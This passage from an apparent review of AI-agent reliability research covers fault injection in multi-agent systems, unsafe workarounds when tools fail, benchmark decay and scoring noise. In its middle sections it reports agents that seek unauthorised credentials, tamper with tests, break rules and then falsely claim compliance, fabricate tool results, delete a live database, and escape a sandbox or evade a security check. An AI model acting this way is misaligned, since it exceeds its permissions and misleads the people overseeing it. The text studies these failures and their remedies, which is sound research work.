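Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's correction loop for the difference, which fits the idea that a later check can stop a cascade. But the systems did different tasks, so the comparison can't show whether structure or task difficulty caused the difference. The researchers also ran each task once and scored only tasks that had succeeded on the clean run, which biases the scores downward, as noted earlier. The bias matters most for Camel, which solved only 33–38% of its clean tasks. Some contradictory requests may also have had no solution.

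When told to trust another agent, GPT-5's judge in Table-Critic usually obeyed and approved the wrong reasoning, leaving the system with a score of 6%. DeepSeek-V3's judge often ignored the order, and the system scored 71%.

AgentChaos, software by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), changes the replies that agents receive from the model provider. The team tested 65 fault configurations on five agent systems and four models. They report that faults lowered the share of tasks solved in one attempt by up to 50 percentage points. Truncated and empty replies did more harm than faults that looked more severe, because they spread without an error message. The systems ranked in the same order of robustness with every model, but lasting faults could outweigh the advantage of a better structure. The published figures are mostly maximums, so they do not show the typical loss.

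### Finding where a fault began

To trace a fault, developers need a record of what each agent received and sent. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that logs every model call, tool call and message. Each entry includes the sender, the receiver and a fingerprint of the text. The tool can also delay, drop or shorten messages at the same points. Such a log would link the $50 report to the fare search, but only a rerun with the right fare would show that the wrong fare caused the approval.

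The researchers tested the tool by delaying one message by a second in ChatDev, a system of agents that writes software, on 30 tasks with five runs each. The delay lengthened runs by 59 seconds on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. A delay changes no text, so unless it triggers a timeout, it gives the agents no reason to do anything differently. Much of the extra time may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers could check by comparing two sets of runs without the delay.

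Finding the origin of a fault automatically is still hard. In AgentChaos, diagnosis of truncated replies was only 4.3% accurate. Labelled examples may help. *Aegis* provides 9,533 trajectories marked with the faulty agent and type of error, and *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 traces covering ten types of fault, with matching fault-free runs.

### Whether more agents dampen or amplify faults

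*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) reports more optimistic results from tests in which agents in six systems were made to produce mistakes on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two structures. Letting agents challenge each other and adding an agent to review messages corrected up to 96.4% of the errors.

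The supervisor structure in *When Messages Go Wrong* did as badly as the chain, but "hierarchical" means something different in that paper. The supervisor received all its evidence in one message from one worker, with no second worker to contradict the first. The faults also differed. Agents in a group can dispute a wrong answer, which isn't possible when a message never arrives.

The results for communication faults also seem to conflict. In Jia and colleagues' tests, MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its solved tasks when messages were repeated, looped back or sent to the wrong agents. Software can filter out the extra messages these faults create, but a lost message leaves agents without information they need.

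*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that when some members gave wrong answers, groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of traditional agents. The comparison was between two kinds of agent, so it doesn't show whether adding members helps. To test that directly, researchers would need to give a single agent and a group the same model, tasks, faults and number of model calls. They would also need to compare a group whose members look up the evidence separately with one whose members share a single lookup.

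## Unsafe workarounds when a tool fails or a task is blocked

An unsafe workaround occurs when an agent meets a failure or obstacle and then pursues its goal through an unauthorised action or presents an invented result as real. A grader that checks only the final state can score this as a success.

An agent can avoid an unsafe workaround by using another route that its permissions cover (legitimate substitution) or by stopping and reporting what it could not do (failing openly).

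| What the rebooking agent does when its usual route fails | Type of response |
|---|---|
| Looks up Saturday's flights in a second search tool it already has | Legitimate substitution |
| Reports that the change did not go through and hands the customer to staff | Failing openly |
| Makes the change without the supervisor's approval that the rules require | Unsafe workaround |
| Quotes a remembered fare as today's price | Unsafe workaround |

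Customers rarely list the tools an agent may use, so an agent can sometimes use a tool that nobody mentioned. For example, if one flight search tool fails, the agent can try another, because searching changes nothing and exposes no private information. But the agent needs the customer's consent if the second tool charges a fee or sends the customer's passport number to another company.

Whether an agent can safely switch to a second tool also depends on why the first one failed. If the first tool timed out, a second tool that makes the same change is a fair substitute, provided the agent checks that the first change did not go through. If the first tool refused because a supervisor has to approve the change, using the second tool bypasses the approval rule, even if the second tool accepts the command.

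Loopholes are harder to classify. Suppose the airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets but sells upgrades to anyone and allows changes to upgraded tickets. An agent that sells the customer an upgrade and then changes the flight has broken no written rule. Whether this is good service depends on what the airline wanted the rule to prevent, and the agent may have to ask.

### Why agents do it

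*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes unsafe workarounds to training that rewards coding agents for finishing tasks. If an agent is rewarded only when its code passes the tests, it gets no reward for stopping to report an obstacle, but it gets the full reward for passing by an unauthorised route unless the grader penalises that.

Another explanation is that instructions leave the limits unclear. An agent might assume that it may do anything the user has not explicitly forbidden.

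An error message such as "Access denied" may reflect a deliberate policy or a badly configured server, and an agent that assumes the server is badly configured may try to work around the restriction.

To test the training explanation, a developer could train two copies of a model, one rewarded only for finishing and one also rewarded for stopping when it should, and give both the same blocked tasks. The other two explanations are easier to test, because a tester can use the same model, task and obstacle and change only how clearly the instructions state the limit, or only whether the error message shows that the block is deliberate. If the agent restates the limit correctly and then breaks it, unclear limits cannot be the whole explanation.

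### Coding tasks with a blocked route

Chen, Zhao and colleagues built *ImpasseBench* from 102 software-repair tasks that can normally be solved. They blocked the tasks in twelve ways, for example by making the source code read-only, and tested eight models with a limit of 80 steps per run. Only outside help could remove six of the blocks.

In 98.6% of runs with these barriers, the agent collected enough evidence to show that it needed help, after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs continued until they hit the limit. The agents could have stopped honestly, because the harness let them submit work marked as unverified.

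The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the agent tried to obtain credentials it had not been given or tampered with the existing tests. Refused attempts also counted. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest share of unsafe runs, at 18.0%. Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were between 3.3% and 4.2%, and the other four models were below 1%.

Every unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence to conclude that it was stuck. The design makes this likely, since an agent has little reason to seek greater access until the system has blocked an ordinary edit. Still, the timing suggests that ignorance of the barrier did not cause the unsafe requests.

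A tool for handing the problem to a human, along with instructions on when to use it, lowered the share of unsafe runs from 3.89% to 0.68%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's share fell to about 4.4%. Agents probably took unsafe workarounds partly because they had no clear sign that stopping was acceptable. However, with faults that clear after a retry, GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes handed the problem over too early, and its repair rate fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

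### Rules that stand in the way

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests obstacles that are clearly deliberate. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven fictional organisations, where an agent receives an ordinary assignment that it cannot complete without breaking a rule. For example, it may have to release a batch of payments when one still lacks a signature. Nobody is available to approve the exception, so the agent should do what it can, then stop and report.

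Twelve open models attempted each task with the rule in an internal document and with the rule stated by the user. They also ran with and without pressure to finish, which consisted of instructions to keep going and up to six automated reminders whenever the agent stopped early. The table shows how often they broke the rule:

| Where the rule appears | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
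| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Under pressure, agents broke document rules in 1.0% (GLM 5.3) to 89.7% (gpt-oss-120b) of runs. Every scenario puts the goal in conflict with a rule, so these rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Unclear instructions therefore cannot explain most of these cases, although some agents may have misjudged whether the rule applied. The user's version of the rule named the items it covered, but an agent working from the document had to check each item's status in the work tools, which may account for part of the gap between the two versions.

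The pressure to finish also had its own effect. In half of the tasks that an agent failed only under pressure, the failure came before any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough to cause it. Lee and colleagues applied the pressure through prompts and did not test models trained for long runs, so the result supports the training explanation only indirectly.

The agents did not reliably report their violations. Across 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, agents falsely claimed in 60 final reports that they had followed the rule, and they acknowledged the violation in only 67.

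### Rates in developers' system cards

A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of obstacle. These are the shares of runs in which each model tried to get around the limit, at the highest reasoning setting:

| Obstacle | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
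| A second model denies an action and says not to try anything similar | 5% | 0% |
| The environment returns an access error or policy warning | 64% | 19% |
| The assigned hacking exercise is extremely hard, and an easier target nearby is out of bounds | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards in its released products. The warnings mostly concerned low-stakes situations. OpenAI built the hacking test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during similar exercises. It reported in its launch announcement that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in such a test, perhaps because that test used different settings.

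Sol ignored an explicit denial far less often than an access error, as the third explanation predicts, but the tasks also differed. Astra's lower rates fit the training explanation, since OpenAI penalises unauthorised actions during training. But the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that change in training.

In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not tell how well either rate would carry over to real systems.

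OpenAI also tested agents on workplace tasks that had a safe solution but included ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. A written policy on when to ask the user for approval lowered the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The tasks weren't designed to include tool failures, so they measure how agents handle unclear permission more than how they respond to an obstacle.

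Serious cases were much rarer when OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). The tests in the table produce higher rates partly because every run starts at or near an obstacle.

Anthropic's system cards also report mixed changes between models. Claude Opus 4.6 showed more "overly agentic behavior" in computer-use tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 took risky actions on its own initiative less often than Sonnet 4.6. The two companies use different tests, so these findings can't be used to rank their models.

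### Invented results

Agents invent results more often when a failure is hard to recognise. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed. None of the nine production prompts the researchers audited included instructions for handling a failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the fabrication rate by about a factor of ten.

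*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* likewise found the most fabrication, up to 38%, when a tool returned part of the data, while outright denials mostly led to honest reports. But refused edits also set off many of the unsafe requests in *ImpasseBench*. A clear refusal makes it harder for the agent to pretend that it has the data, but it doesn't remove the incentive to get past the barrier. Better error messages may therefore reduce fabrication more than unauthorised actions.

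Agents also invent results when nothing has failed. In the MCP-Injector experiment described earlier, answers without tool evidence were only somewhat less common when the faults were switched off.

### Two documented incidents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze meant to prevent any changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after queries returned nothing and had ignored an instruction to wait for approval. It also told him that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it. According to NDTV, Lemkin also accused the agent of creating fake data and reports to cover up bugs.

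The public account relies heavily on Lemkin's posts and the agent's own explanation, but an explanation that a model generates after the event is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation should protect live data regardless of why the agent deleted it.

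The second case involves an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which OpenAI told the model to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed those instead and published its results there, although its isolated environment was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another task, a security check blocked the model from reaching other systems' private solutions. It kept trying and told the user that it was avoiding the check.

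OpenAI paused access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, because it had noticed that its models tended to forget them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious breach in the following weeks.

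### Whether these are ordinary mistakes

Many of these actions may be ordinary mistakes by an agent whose permissions were unclear. In one case that OpenAI's monitor flagged, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes directly from unreviewed code, and Astra overrode a safeguard to do it. In another, Astra gave an automated helper broader permissions than the job needed. A new employee could make either mistake while trying to help. The UK institute's finding that clearer limits removed nearly all the violations supports this explanation.

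This reply does not cover every case. Most of the sampled agents in *Unfinished-Bench* had written down the rule before breaking it, and OpenAI's long-running model acknowledged that it was avoiding a security check. The instruction to post only to Slack was also explicit, although another document conflicted with it. An unclear limit also does not excuse a false report afterwards, unless the agent sincerely misjudged whether the rule applied.

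The right remedy depends on why the agent took an unsafe workaround. Clearer instructions and a way to ask for help should prevent many honest mistakes, but stopping an agent that breaks a limit it understood requires controls outside the model, such as an account with no access to the live database.

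## Live websites, ageing benchmarks and unreliable test infrastructure

Suppose a tester scores the rebooking agent in March and again in June, with the same model and harness, and the second score is five points lower. The airline may have rebuilt its site, or the answer key may list a flight that no longer exists. The test machine may have run out of memory, or the model's provider may have refused some calls. The drop may also be ordinary variation between runs. The agent has not become worse in any of these cases. A tester who does the clean runs of a perturbation test in March and the altered runs in June will mistake any such difference for an effect of the perturbation.

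### Live sites and frozen copies

A live environment is the real website or service as it is on the day of the test. A frozen environment is a fixed local copy, which the tester can reset before every run. WebArena, for example, consists of four self-contained web applications with 812 tasks and programs that check the results. It will look the same next year, but it has no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or slow connections. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that no existing benchmark is realistic, repeatable and easy to extend at the same time, because live sites change, frozen ones leave out such disruptions, and people write and check most tasks by hand.

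Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, shows how fast tasks on live websites expire. It scores agents on saved pages, so people notice outdated tasks only when they try them on the real sites. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding by the developers of its successor, Online-Mind2Web, that nearly half of the tasks were out of date within two years. They also cite a check in which 12% of a sample had expired within one year. Losing half in two years at a steady rate would mean losing about 29% a year, well above 12%, perhaps because the two checks covered different tasks or defined expiry differently.

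Freezing a site does not correct mistakes in the tasks written for it. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), researchers at ServiceNow have since audited WebArena and released a corrected version, WebArena Verified. A frozen copy also becomes less like the current web each year, and the old page designs in *TIMEWARP* are an extreme case of this.

Public benchmarks, live or frozen, also age as their answers spread. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found eight cases in which agents given a set of web-search tasks located the answers online instead of doing the search. They also had to discard runs that had cost about $1,000 because the ready-made agent they used, from τ-bench's official code, came with worked examples taken from the test itself.

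Yuan and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by having language models build the websites. One model plans a task, a second builds the site, a third adds pop-ups, cookie dialogs and delays, and a fourth replays the solution in a real browser. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74.1%) passed the replay. Each site is a set of files that needs no outside service, so it can't change over time. However, the replay only shows that a task can be solved. A model generated the pop-ups, dialogs and delays, and showing that they are realistic would require comparing agents' results on these pages with their results on real websites.

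### One hundred tasks on live sites

Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, gives an unusually detailed account of testing an agent on live sites. In the WebRetriever Challenge, an agent starts at a given web address, operates the site and returns a single answer. Han developed an agent on 100 public tasks and sorted them by the best result in any run. Some tasks belong in more than one row:

| Best result across all runs | Tasks |
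|---|---|
| Correct answer | About 55 |
| Reference answer out of date or based on another definition | 13 |
| Site unreachable from Han's network | 16 |
| Other failures, such as CAPTCHAs, embedded charts and wrong decisions | About 13 |

If the second and third rows don't overlap, an agent that made no mistakes would have scored 71 out of 100 on that network. Not all of the 13 disputed answers were out of date. In one, the reference answer and the agent's answer used different periods for global warming potential, 100 years and 20 years, which is a fault in the question. Han made these judgments alone and had built the agent being judged. Another network might have reached some of the 16 sites.

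The official score, on 100 hidden tasks, rose from 31 to 57 in five days while the model stayed the same. The early score was low partly because the provider's software shrank each screenshot before the model saw it, so the harness placed every click at three-quarters of the intended distance from the top and left edges. On 24 matched tasks, the corrected version solved 20, including all 8 that the earlier version had solved. The corrected version included other changes too, but Han attributes most of the gain to fixing the click positions.

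The first submission also ran out of time after 79 of the 100 tasks. Han estimates that about seven of the ten points gained in the second submission came from finishing more tasks. The harness changed between the submissions, so the agent was not strictly the same, but a reader who took the first score as a measure of the model would have badly underrated it.

### Command-line tasks that broke after release

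Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs each of its 89 command-line tasks in a container, an isolated package of software with its own files, but some tasks download software or read public web pages, and these change. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the tasks, although people and language models had reviewed the benchmark before release. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed. In 16, the instructions did not match the grader. In 8, the limits on memory, time or processors were too tight or the software setup was faulty. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

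These defects can lower or raise a score. One task's grader required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions did not mention this. In another task, a faulty setup left the grader without the correct answer, so it accepted work it should have rejected. After the repair, that task's average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

Buchanan and colleagues published the repaired tasks as version 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Their figures for the 28 repaired tasks imply that the changes raised the average score on the whole benchmark by about four points, if scores on the other 61 tasks stayed the same. Five tasks on which the old grader had often rejected valid solutions account for more than three of those points. Individual agents' scores moved by up to 12 points and their leaderboard positions by up to three places, but the overall order hardly changed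 (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order).

### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard, and Anthropic traced the difference to how strictly each side enforced memory limits. A test system can set both the resources it reserves for a container and the point at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's system tolerated such spikes.

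Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports what happened when the company kept the model, harness and tasks fixed and varied only the resources, in six steps from strict limits to none:

| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, at the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
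| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources up to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the agent solve tasks with more resource-intensive methods. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the calculation themselves and stay within the limit. Changing the limit therefore changes which approach scores well. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks that need less memory, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

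Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench does not remove this effect. Where a limit was too tight, it now allows at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader need, but an agent's own method may need more. Two of the tasks that improved with extra memory in Anthropic's test kept their old memory limits in the new version.

Time limits can matter even more. Over half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ran out of time. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the original time, the gap closed. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was mostly speed. Speed is still worth measuring, since an airline customer needs a new flight quickly, but a single score at one time limit combines speed with ability.

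### Crashed and incomplete runs

A tester also has to decide what to do with runs that did not end normally. Buchanan and colleagues graded timed-out runs on whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of them passed. In those runs the agent had produced a correct result but had not stopped, so counting every timeout as a failure would have missed these successes.

In the same analysis, about 27% of the collected trials produced no usable result because of crashes, login errors, provider interruptions and similar problems. Buchanan and colleagues left these trials out, a choice that can change an agent's score. For example, if 27% of an agent's runs crash and it succeeds in 60% of the rest, its score is 60% when the crashed runs are left out and 44% when they count as failures.

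Which score is fairer depends on why the runs crashed. A provider outage is unrelated to the task, so it is reasonable to leave out the runs it crashed. But Anthropic found that when a run exhausts its memory, the agent was often already failing, so discarding that run makes the agent look better than it is. The 27% figure combines both kinds of crash, so it measures how unreliable the test systems were but not how far any score was wrong.

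Infrastructure problems can keep some benchmark tasks from running. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for this reason. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

### Silent failures at the model provider

Unlike a crash, a call that exceeds the provider's rate limit may leave no record. If the harness neither retries the call nor reports the problem, the agent may return an empty or incomplete answer, which the grader marks as wrong. Kapoor and colleagues encountered this problem while running agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They do not report how often it happened, so the size of the effect is unknown.

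Kapoor and colleagues measured a broader group of obstacles by having a language model read the records of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The obstacles may not have caused all of these failures, because an agent can work around a missing file and then fail for another reason. Kapoor and colleagues did not rerun tasks with the obstacle removed, so the figure doesn't show how many failures were the test system's fault.

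The provider can also change the model without changing its name. When DeepSeek released an updated version of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving it at the same address that day. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts, could send one call to a copy that stores the model's numbers at lower precision and the next to a higher-precision copy. Two evaluations under the same model name may therefore have tested different models.

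### Ten identical runs

Even when nothing in the setup changes, the score does. To measure how much, the researchers behind *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran three open-weight coding models in two harnesses, each at its usual temperature and at temperature zero. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Four of the combinations show the pattern:

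| Model and harness | Temperature | Average score | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

In the 12 combinations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness. Testers who use temperature zero to reduce noise may therefore weaken the agent without making its scores more consistent.

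Results for individual tasks varied far more between runs than the averages did. In the R2E-Gym harness used to train it, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. With five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

The runs separated early. In the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview's runs typically first differed at the fifth token (a word or part of a word) after the shared instructions at temperature 1, and at about the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until one run continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

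This example is suggestive, but the first difference shows only where two runs stopped being identical. Many early differences are probably harmless changes of wording, and the step that decides the outcome may come much later. To find that step, the researchers would have to restart a run from several points and see where its chance of success changes.

### Which differences between agents to trust

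The table uses these measurements to estimate roughly how large a gap between two equally good agents would appear by chance 5% of the time. The estimates assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points for one run of 500 tasks, the median in that study. The last column applies the same per-task variation to a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench.

| Runs per agent | 500 tasks | 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
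| 1 | 4.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.1 points |

A three-point lead after one run each is therefore weak evidence on 500 tasks and almost no evidence on 89. Reliably detecting a gap of a given size takes more runs than the table suggests.

Repeating a benchmark reduces random variation but does not remove differences caused by the setup, such as two companies using different memory limits. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads below three points unless the setups are documented and match. That threshold is too low if the time limits or task versions also differ, because repairs have changed scores by up to 12 points and time limits by 20 or more. When setups differ, readers can trust the broad ranking of agents but not the exact gaps between their scores.

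In a perturbation test, the tester can remove much of this problem by alternating clean and altered runs on the same machines in the same hours, so that a slow provider or a change to the website affects both about equally. Over longer periods, the tester can also keep a reference agent, built on an open-weight model that is stored and run locally, and test it alongside the others. If its score falls by five points between March and June, the tester should inspect the website, the answer key and the machines before blaming any other agent for a lower score. The reference agent will not reveal every problem, because a change can affect agents unequally, as the Terminal-Bench repairs did.

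### Continuously maintained benchmarks

Buchanan and colleagues propose maintaining benchmarks like software, with regular repairs, numbered releases and a public record of every change. In their process, one language model collects the task files, earlier runs and public complaints. A second identifies the defect and drafts a repair, and a third reruns the reference solution and looks for errors in the diagnosis. Human maintainers decide what to change.

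The method found real defects but missed others. Its published accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 implies that it flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. This comparison favours the method, which had helped to choose the repairs. In a more independent trial, people reviewed 34 tasks from a different collection. The method flagged 14 of them, and reviewers confirmed 12. It missed faults including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. The researchers conclude that finding such faults may require subject knowledge.

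Repairs can also change a benchmark's difficulty. When the instructions and the grader conflict, the maintainers can tell the agent what the grader requires or make the grader accept any correct solution. An earlier repaired version of Terminal-Bench, by the developer Z.ai, added the grader's requirements to the instructions, which gives away part of the solution. Version 2.1 more often changed the grader. Public complaints may also bias the repairs, because people have more reason to report a correct solution that failed than a wrong one that passed.

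Scores on a new release also can't be compared directly with older ones. An agent that scored 50% on version 2.0 and 54% on version 2.1 has probably not improved, since the repairs alone raised scores by about four points on average. Maintainers have to rerun older agents on every new version. Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most of their evaluations.

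Language models often disagreed about which Terminal-Bench tasks had broken because of outside changes, so Buchanan and colleagues rely on rerunning the reference solution, which fails when a download or software package has changed. This method is least useful for answers taken from live websites. For a question such as the current price of a flight, the reference is often a stored answer, and there may be nothing to rerun. Han suggests saving a dated screenshot with each answer, which would help a reviewer distinguish an outdated answer from an agent's mistake, though someone would still have to look up the new answer. WebRetriever has 1,550 tasks on 800 websites. If its tasks expire at the rates reported for Mind2Web, between 12% and 29% a year, its maintainers will have to replace or correct roughly 190 to 450 of them in the first year.

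## Whether stronger models are less brittle

A "stronger" model can be one that scores higher on clean runs, has more parameters, or belongs to a later generation. These traits often go together, but a newer model can be smaller and a larger one can score no higher, so the link between each trait and brittleness needs its own test. Most studies test only one trait, so two studies that reach opposite answers may both be right.

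### Ten models on two benchmarks

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu and colleagues compared ten models from seven developers on 25 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark and 25 from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional assignments in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task had twelve altered versions, one for each of the three kinds of edit described earlier (a removal, an irrelevant addition or an error) in each of four inputs. Every model ran once on each version, in OpenAI's Codex harness.

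The table lists the models by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each arrow runs from the clean score to the altered one.

| Model | Index | APEX-Agents | Relative loss | Toolathlon | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
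| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
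| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |

Every model did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. The average of the ten models' individual relative losses was 21.6% on APEX-Agents and 29.9% on Toolathlon.

Models with a higher index score tended to lose less, but the association was weak and not significant on either benchmark. The published scores imply rank correlations of about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon, and with ten models a correlation would need to be about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. The three models at the top of the index lost less than half as much on average as the other seven, but this comparison depends on which models count as the top group. If Qwen3.8-Max, two points below Kimi-K3, is included,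 the gap on APEX-Agents shrinks from 19 percentage points to 8.

Robustness on one benchmark was also almost unrelated to robustness on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.05 between the two sets of losses. Newer models were not consistently more robust than their predecessors. Kimi-K3 lost a smaller share than Kimi-K2.6 on both benchmarks, while GLM-5.2 did better than GLM-5.1 on APEX-Agents and much worse on Toolathlon. Kimi-K3's very small loss on APEX-Agents is less impressive because its altered score of 39.0 is far below Kimi-K2.6's 58.4.

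### Which edits did the damage

Five of the models have separate scores for each kind of edit. On APEX-Agents, the harm was spread across many kinds of edit, though errors in the written procedures were slightly more harmful than the rest. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more harm than any other edit. Much of the brittleness measured there may therefore be a failure to ask questions.

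Xu and colleagues also compared 67 edits to tool descriptions and tool lists, using Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a description, for example to claim that a file reader accepts only certain file types, lowered success by 21.1 points. Adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3 points, and removing a real one lowered it by 5.3. They suggest that a false description does more harm because the tool still works and no error message appears. This explanation fits the earlier results on silent faults, but the comparison rests on few tasks. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19, and each of the smaller drops is a net loss of one.

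Success rates also don't measure the extra tokens used in some successful runs. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average when it succeeded on altered tasks than when it succeeded on clean ones. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase.

### Failures with no sign of doubt

Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the clean one. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two others, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it stated a problem clearly, then gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later steps.

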